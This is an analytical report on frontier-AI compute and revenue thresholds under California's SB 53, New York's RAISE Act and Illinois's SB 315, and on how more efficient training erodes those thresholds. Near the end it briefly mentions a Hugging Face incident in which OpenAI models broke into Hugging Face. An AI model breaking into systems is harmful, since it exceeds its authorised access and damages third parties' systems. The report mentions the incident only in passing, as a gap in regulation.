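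*More on SB 53*, a blog post written shortly before the bill passed, argues that the retailer is not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to compute that "the person has used" and the retailer used only 10^23 operations. A reader replied that the counting rule includes "the original training run" and does not specify who must have carried it out.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also wrote that the law seemed to count the compute used to train the original model. His example was Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one that was large enough, it might qualify as a frontier developer, although its business is renting out homes. Airbnb might not be able to tell whether it qualified, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

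The narrower reading fits the law better. It gives effect to the words "the person has used", and the Legislature's findings state that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The retailer is not small, but the broader reading would also make a three-person start-up a frontier developer if it fine-tuned the same model on a rented machine. Still, the text is unclear enough that a cautious company may prefer to count all of a model's compute. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate its cumulative compute.

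Curl pointed out that the narrower reading would let companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fine-tune open-weight models and sell products close to the frontier with little oversight. He suggested counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. He thought the Department of Technology could make this change itself, but the enacted law only allows it to recommend the change.

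A frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. *More on SB 53* warned that this might make the company that trained the original model responsible for changes made by others, and trade associations asked for a clause ruling that out. The Legislature did not add one, but because the duty arises when a developer deploys the modified version, it most naturally covers only versions that the developer releases itself.

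### Whether revenue belongs in the test

The practical case for a revenue test is that a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of a safety framework and regular risk summaries more easily than a start-up can. Identical duties may therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors. *More on SB 53* accepts this argument as a practical matter, although it opposes the bill as a whole.

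Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued instead that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced its letter in September. The argument is a good reason for a compute threshold but a weak one for adding a revenue test, because a small company without a powerful model is already outside the law. The revenue test matters only for a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

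At 2024 prices, such a company had spent about $70 million or more on compute, so it could probably have afforded to write a safety framework. The case for helping smaller developers gets stronger as compute prices fall, because compliance would take a larger share of their budgets.

The main objection is that a developer's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so whether its developer earned $50 million last year or $50 billion. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made this argument in September, asking legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted the California report's warning about developer-level thresholds and its example of DeepSeek.

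DeepSeek is a better argument against SB 53's compute threshold than against its revenue test, because removing the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek's V3 model under the law. V3, the basis for the R1 reasoning model, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of California's threshold.

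A revenue test can also distort companies' decisions. *More on SB 53* compares it to a French rule that takes effect at fifty employees, which gives companies a reason to stay just below that size. A large company might pay a smaller, independent one to train a model for it. And because SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, a bank or hospital chain that trained a frontier model would enter the upper tier even if it earned nothing from AI. The post cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, but predicts that nearly all of those outside the AI industry will license models rather than train their own.

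The cost of training is closer to what the law is meant to measure, because it concerns the model and shows what the developer can afford. A Michigan bill relied on spending alone. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A cost test like this could include a laboratory with no revenue, but it covers fewer models of a given size as compute becomes cheaper. A revenue test avoids this problem, and company accounts are easier to check than the market price of a training run.

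SB 53's two tiers are a reasonable compromise on incidents, which even the smallest frontier developer must report. They are harder to defend on risk assessment, because the public may learn nothing about the dangers of a start-up's model until something goes wrong. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

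## New York's RAISE Act: from a compute-cost test to California's revenue test (2025–2026)

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. As passed, the bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its financial test was based on a developer's spending on compute rather than its revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewrite, which uses California's definitions and $500 million revenue test.

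New Yorkers call such a rewrite a chapter amendment. The governor and legislative leaders agree on changes before she signs a bill, and the legislature passes them in a second bill early in the next session. Lawmakers introduced this second bill on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It repealed and replaced the entire original article and postponed the law's start to 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. The cost test was therefore probably New York law for about a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

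### The text signed in December 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) recognised two kinds of frontier model:

- an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million
- a smaller model that someone made by distilling such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

The duties applied only to "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Any company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million, already met the spending condition, so that condition made a difference only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

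Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol. It could not release the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

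Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. But a company could not have avoided the law by buying a finished model from a university, because if a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the new owner became the large developer.

Some summaries of the bill Hochul signed include provisions it did not contain. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, incorrectly lists an annual audit, whistleblower protections and a $5 million spending test for any single frontier model. The signed bill's $5 million figure applied only to distilled models.

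### How the original priced compute

The December text defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in a model's "final training run", based on the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. Developers calculated this cost themselves. The calculation had to be reasonable, but they did not have to send the result to the state.

The compute-cost test used published American rental prices, regardless of what a developer actually paid. A company with its own data centre had to price its chips as if it had rented them, and a discount from a cloud provider made no difference. A Chinese laboratory would also have used American prices.

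Counting only the final run left out failed attempts, smaller experiments and salaries. Most of the 50% that Clark added to his estimate for bugs and cluster failures would not have counted. The rule was less clear about later stages of training. A developer that pre-trained a model and then trained it separately with reinforcement learning could have argued that only one of these was the final run.

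The text also did not specify which chip's price to use. At Clark's prices, a developer using Nvidia's older A100 chips would have met the $100 million test as soon as it passed 10^26 operations, while one using H100s would have needed about 1.44 × 10^26. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could therefore have had different legal status because one developer used newer chips.

New York's original text had a pricing rule similar to the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, but without that bill's inflation adjustment or yearly updates to the compute figures. Cheaper computing would have narrowed the law's coverage unless the legislature amended it.

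### What the distillation clause would have covered

The clause addressed a gap that remains in the EU and California, where the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended regulating any student whose teacher was above the threshold. The clause was similar but added a $5 million minimum. At Clark's H100 price, $5 million buys about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered models trained with about 7% of the compute in the main threshold.

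The distillation provision covered a model only if its teacher had passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. That would have excluded models distilled from GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and models distilled from other distilled models. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher, and the developer had to have used supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output. A developer that used the teacher only to score answers during reinforcement learning might have been outside the definition.

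The total-spending condition was the most important limit on the clause. A company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would not have become a large developer until its seventeenth. The clause would mainly have affected companies that had already trained a very large model and then sold cheaper, distilled versions of it. They would have needed a safety protocol for each of those versions as well.

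### What changed in March 2026

The amendment, Senate bill S8828, copies California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. It removes both cost tests, the distillation clause and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

| | Signed 19 December 2025 | Signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | Foundation model with more than 10^26 operations |
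| Distilled model | Covered above $5 million in compute, if its teacher was above the main threshold | No separate rule |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates |
| Other developers of frontier models | No duties | Basic report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
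| Unfinished training run | Not covered | Covered once training begins |
| Later fine-tuning | No rule | Added to the total |
| Universities | Any accredited institution doing academic research | Those in New York State, plus the state's Empire AI research consortium |
| Buyer of all rights in a model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

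Both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a limit that SB 53 does not contain. The new university exemption is narrower, so a Massachusetts university whose frontier model was available in New York would now be a frontier developer. Few universities, however, could pay for a training run of that size.

From January 2027, large frontier developers must also register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, which means filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The regulator will publish a list of the companies that file, showing which developers accept that they meet both the compute test and the revenue test. California has no such register. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when New York's attorney general announced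 a special unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Three developers under both texts

A company that distils another developer's frontier model for $6 million, and has trained nothing else, has no duties under either version. Under the December version, its model would have counted as a frontier model, but its spending would have been $94 million short of the $100 million that made a company a large developer. Under the March version, the model doesn't count as a frontier model, because $6 million buys about 8.6 × 10^24 operations at Clark's H100 price, less than a tenth of the threshold. The teacher model's compute isn't added because the counting rule covers changes to an earlier model, and distillation normally produces a different one.

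For a start-up that has spent $150 million on one training run and earns $100 million a year, the amendment makes a large difference. Its money would buy about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, so under the December text it was a large developer with every duty in the law. It is now a frontier developer below the revenue test. It must publish the basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, but it does not have to register. As in California, the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. (If the start-up had spread the $150 million over three equal runs, each would have used about 7 × 10^25 operations, and neither version would cover it.)

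The amendment has the opposite effect on a company with $20 billion in revenue and a single model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. On H100s that run would have cost about $76 million at Clark's price. This is below the December cost threshold, so the company would have had no duties. Under the amendment it is a large frontier developer and has all the duties that come with that status. The rewrite weakened the law for developers with large training budgets and little revenue, but extended it to high-revenue companies whose training runs are just above 10^26 operations. The number of such companies exempt under the cost test would have grown as compute prices fell.

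### Why Hochul wanted the change, and what her critics said

Hochul gave two reasons. In her signing memo for the original act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also said that building on California's framework would create "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting*. She did not explain in either statement why revenue is a better test than compute cost, and the wish for a common benchmark was a reason to copy whichever test California had chosen.

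Industry opponents had also complained about differences between states. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had attacked the bill in an advertisement as part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The advertisement targeted Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's draft thought the fund had scared her. Bores had held an event that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

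The industry was divided. According to Lapowsky's sources, the local trade group Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked.

The sponsors wanted to keep the cost test because many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They also thought the test would cover more Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenue. Their argument was sound for any company with a model above 10^26 operations, and the rule that developers calculate compute costs at American prices strengthened it.

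Critics had a weaker case against dropping the distillation clause, which probably would not have covered DeepSeek at the time its cheap models alarmed legislators. One of Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's side had "let China off the hook" by removing the clause, which was meant for companies like DeepSeek. But the clause would have applied only if DeepSeek had used a teacher model above 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. In September 2024, three months before DeepSeek released V3, ABC News knew of no publicly available model above 10^26. The clause might have covered DeepSeek later, when it had more money.

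*Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on federal proposals, calls the exemption of well-funded laboratories with no revenue the "Ilya loophole". New York's loophole is narrower, because such a laboratory still has the duties of an ordinary frontier developer.

Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, accepted the compromise after winning some changes to Hochul's draft. They secured the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office to run the law. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", but the New York Law Journal (2025) wrote that the amendments had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach.

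### Who can change New York's definitions

Only the legislature can change the 10^26 and $500 million figures, by passing another law.

The new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders, including "recommended updates to this article, if any". California specifically requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. DIGIT could recommend a new threshold or leave the subject out of its report.

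Unlike any California agency under SB 53, DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine both describe this power as broad. But a court would probably strike down a rule that replaced 10^26 with 10^27, lowered the revenue figure to $100 million, or brought back the distillation clause, because such a rule would contradict the statute instead of implementing it.

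Within those limits, DIGIT could settle questions that California's text leaves open, such as whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the original developer's compute to its own, and whether operations used to generate synthetic data count. It could also set a margin of error for estimates, as the European Commission has done. Such rules could move a company across the threshold without changing the threshold itself. DIGIT could also ask large frontier developers for their compute totals when they register, because the disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires.

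The office can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's if it is at least substantially equivalent. This would change the source of a frontier developer's reporting rules, but not the definition of a frontier developer.

If California changes its definitions, New York's stay the same, because the legislature copied SB 53's wording without referring to the California statute. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered by SB 53 but would remain a frontier developer in New York. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, many more companies would have duties there but not in New York. The stricter state might still determine what the public learns, since a safety framework that a company publishes on its website for one state is available to everyone.

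### Illinois adopts the same thresholds

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to use this model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 10^26 threshold, rule for adding compute from later fine-tuning, and $500 million revenue test. The revenue test applies to the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, although Capitol News Illinois described the law as covering models that generate more than $500 million a year.

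The scope differs from New York's in several smaller ways:

- A frontier developer is a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. California and New York use "has trained", so a company that finished its last frontier model before 2027 has a somewhat better argument in Illinois that the law does not cover it.
- Universities have no exemption.
- The registration duty applies to models developed, deployed or operated in Illinois, but the law has no general clause limiting its other duties in this way.
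- The law encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below 10^26, without requiring it.
- Cities and counties cannot regulate frontier models themselves, so they cannot set a lower threshold.

The revenue test also has greater consequences in Illinois, where a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI with new* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. In Illinois, a frontier developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million will have to undergo an annual audit as well as adopt a safety framework.

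Illinois law provides less for updates than New York law. The Illinois emergency management agency must report every year from January 2029 and may recommend changes to the law, but it has no general power to make rules about how developers count compute. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, a separate bill with the same name as SB 315, would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions, but SB 315 does not. Setting a new compute threshold in all three states would take three separate acts. New York's first required report is still one year away, and Illinois's is two years away.

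## What the thresholds catch and miss as training becomes more efficient (2025–2026)

The compute thresholds in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have not changed since lawmakers adopted them, while training methods have improved a great deal. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that pose no unusual danger and miss models that do. By December 2026 there was evidence of both problems, although much of it consists of estimates because developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

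### How many models exceed the thresholds

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. The Future Society had counted two in December 2023. Only two of Epoch's 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch called the Opus 4 figure speculative and thought the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model could be on either side of the American threshold of 10^26.

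Epoch rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer had published too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch often estimated it from the model's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to the scores of models with known compute. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

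Several models on the list are no longer among the world's best, and some may never have been. Mistral Large, from early 2024, is just above the EU threshold at 1.1 × 10^25. The list also includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which have little to do with hacking or biological weapons. (Epoch inferred their compute from the quality of their videos and their developers' resources.) The EU's rebuttal procedure is meant for models like these.

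Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how fast these counts will grow. The calculation goes like this:

1. Project the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. On past trends, the largest run grows about 4.6-fold a year.
2. Assume that other models are spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with a few near the top and many far below.
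3. Extend the growth in the number of notable models, which has been about 18% a year.
4. Draw random samples from the resulting distribution and count how many exceed each threshold.

Epoch's median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch also ran a conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and an aggressive one, in which it reaches about $1 trillion. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used Epoch's database to separately forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, and Sexton takes a figure for 2030 from Epoch's research.

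| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, The Future Society's count | 2 | 0 |
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI's estimates | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | not given | about 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 103 to 306 | not given |
| 2030, projections from Sexton and Epoch AI | 357 | about 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

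Epoch counts only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time. It also counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. Regulators could therefore have to deal with more models than Epoch counts. At 10^23 operations, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, Epoch knew of at least 324 models and considered only 156 notable.

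Nobody appears to have published a full count for late 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the projections are on course. Sexton wrote in May 2026 that only a handful of models had probably passed 10^26, but he was relying on Epoch AI's research from a year earlier. The largest training run known to Epoch was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, barely larger than the estimate for Grok 3. The scarcity of confirmed larger runs could mean that companies are keeping them secret or have found ways to do without them.

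### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave some evidence for the second explanation on 4 December 2026. He said that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and some much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, not only from more compute.

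He later clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's low totals are therefore not just the result of leaving out post-training, which SB 53 also counts.

McCandlish did not name the models or give a total for any of them. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the operations used to generate synthetic data, or whether it had distilled any of these models from larger ones. "Most" also allows for exceptions among the top models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10^26 operations and that several of its Opus models were below. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26. If his new guess is right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's best models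 but misses some of the next best.

A single frontier model is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it needs a safety framework whatever compute its other models use. But the law requires reports on individual models only for frontier models. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without publishing the summary of risk assessments required for one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. A rival whose best model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, even if that model matched Anthropic's. Both companies' models would be at nine times the EU threshold. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the American threshold to 10^25.

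McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This claim is harder to assess because the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger gap in some respects. On Epoch AI's list, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25), Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25) are all above the EU threshold and below the American one. DeepSeek's V3 is below both. These models are older, but in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind the best closed models. That comparison measures ability, so it does not show whether GLM-5.3 is above either threshold.

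*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for open models, at least for some duties, because other people can train them further and the developer cannot withdraw them. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has one.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. These gains are hard to measure because few companies rerun old methods at full scale for comparison.

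Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, made this comparison at a small scale. They took an openly published training recipe and a public data set representative of each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

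Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found a faster rate, with better algorithms for language models worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold increase a year.

Patel and Han's largest training runs were ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations, which could bias their result. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations but gives a fourfold gain at 10^25. Small experiments would then understate progress at the frontier.

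The measured rate of efficiency progress also depends on which models are compared. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A researcher who starts from an inefficient model like Grok 4 will measure very rapid progress when a more efficient one catches up. Starting from the most efficient model of the same year would give a slower rate.

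Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict code from its own software that they have not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods reduce a model's error, so this is not a measurement of efficiency. Together with McCandlish's statement, though, it suggests that the estimates of slower progress are rather low for the leading companies.

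For a given rate, the effect on a threshold is simple to calculate:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ r^t

C₀ is the compute needed for some level of ability today, r is the yearly improvement in efficiency, and C(t) is the compute needed for the same ability t years later. Take a threefold improvement each year and a model that needs 10^26 operations now. A year later the same ability takes 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and after two years:

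10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

So about two years after a model is trained with compute exactly at California's threshold, a competitor can match it using roughly the EU's threshold. After three years, matching it takes 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which puts the new model below both thresholds.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
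|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small experiments | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | Doubling every nine months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | Illustration | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the requirement falls well below 10^26 within two years. Biden set that threshold in October 2023, more than three years before New York's law takes effect.

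### Opposite corrections

As training becomes more efficient, a legislature can keep covering the same abilities by lowering its threshold every year or two. But the largest training runs have also been growing, by about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI, so a legislature that wants to cover only the largest models has to raise its threshold at that rate.

Suppose that the largest run this year takes 10^26 operations and that both trends continue:

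| Year | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest run (5-fold growth) | Threshold that keeps covering today's abilities (3-fold efficiency gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year later | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Two years later | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

After two years the two thresholds differ by a factor of 225. A threshold left at 10^26 covers many models far behind the leaders and misses efficient new models that can do everything today's best model can. No single number fixes both problems, so a regulator first has to decide whether the law should cover models that are ahead of others or models that can do certain dangerous things.

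Total spending on compute is also growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but not all of that money goes into single training runs. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was $433 million in all of 2023. For July to September 2026 alone it was almost $10 billion, or more than $100 million a day. At Clark's 2024 price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million before any allowance for failures, which is less than one day of Anthropic's spending.

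Much of that money presumably pays for answering customers' questions. Developers also spend heavily on experiments to find out which training methods work before starting a long run, according to Transformer. The EU's guidelines leave failed experiments out of a model's compute total, and SB 53 counts only the training of the model itself. A company can therefore spend more on research, find a more efficient method, and produce a better model with less compute counted toward the thresholds.

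### How equal totals produce unequal models

Efficiency gains apply to more or less everyone who learns of them. Other techniques weaken the correlation between compute and ability even among models trained in the same year.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' pre-training loss (their error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training) with their scores on an index of ability. He points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning does not affect pre-training loss. The gaps in the table, which uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), therefore show how much can change after pre-training.

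| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four and still scored well below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130 and 140. Epoch roughly estimates that they also used nearly the same training compute, at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25.

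The EU and the states count operations spent on reinforcement learning. But such an operation seems able to add far more ability than one spent on pre-training, so two models with the same total may differ greatly in ability. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to estimate o1's compute from its test scores. Since the first models of this type appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this kind of training.

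Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the teacher model's compute does not count towards the student's total. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, adds pruning, which shrinks a finished model by removing parameters, and quantisation, which shrinks it by storing them less precisely. With each technique, a developer gets a small model with much of a large one's ability, so the developers of two models that can do the same things may have different legal duties.

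New designs can have a similar effect. *Beyond FLOPs* gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Under the formula 6 × N × D, training on a sixth of the tokens takes a sixth of the compute. If the saving held at a large scale, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would shrink to 5 × 10^25, and SB 53 would no longer cover the model.

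Finally, a developer can use more computation when the model answers a question. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. If it writes 1,000 solutions to a hard problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and picks the best, that takes 2 × 10^18 operations, or a five-millionth of a training run at the EU threshold. The answer may be much better than the model's first attempt, but none of this computation counts toward the thresholds. Computing capacity for this purpose is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

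Such gains can come long after a developer has calculated a model's total training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that changes made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 or more.

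### Objections and replies

Before most of this evidence existed, Sara Hooker questioned whether a model's risks change once its training passes some amount of compute. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk. The 2026 figures support the first conclusion. If one company can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations while another uses 5 × 10^26, neither total is a good guide to how dangerous the model is.

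A model can be dangerous even if it took very little compute to train. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. SB 53 does not cover specialised tools like this, regardless of compute, because it applies only to general models.

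*Beyond FLOPs*, by two lawyers at the firm Cravath, focuses more on incentives. They argue that a threshold may push developers towards designs that need less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers might also stop training just below the threshold and release a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with further training.

The first of these effects is probably small. An earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, notes that start-ups, universities and most Chinese developers already have to economise on compute. They would look for efficient methods even without a law. Stopping training early is more plausible for a company whose planned total is only slightly above 10^26, but SB 53's duties are light, and a weaker product could cost the company more than a safety report.

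Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the measure is imprecise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination to determine how risky they are. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom's veto in 2024, calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Without an easy way to exclude most models, every developer would have to test its models or argue about whether the law applied.

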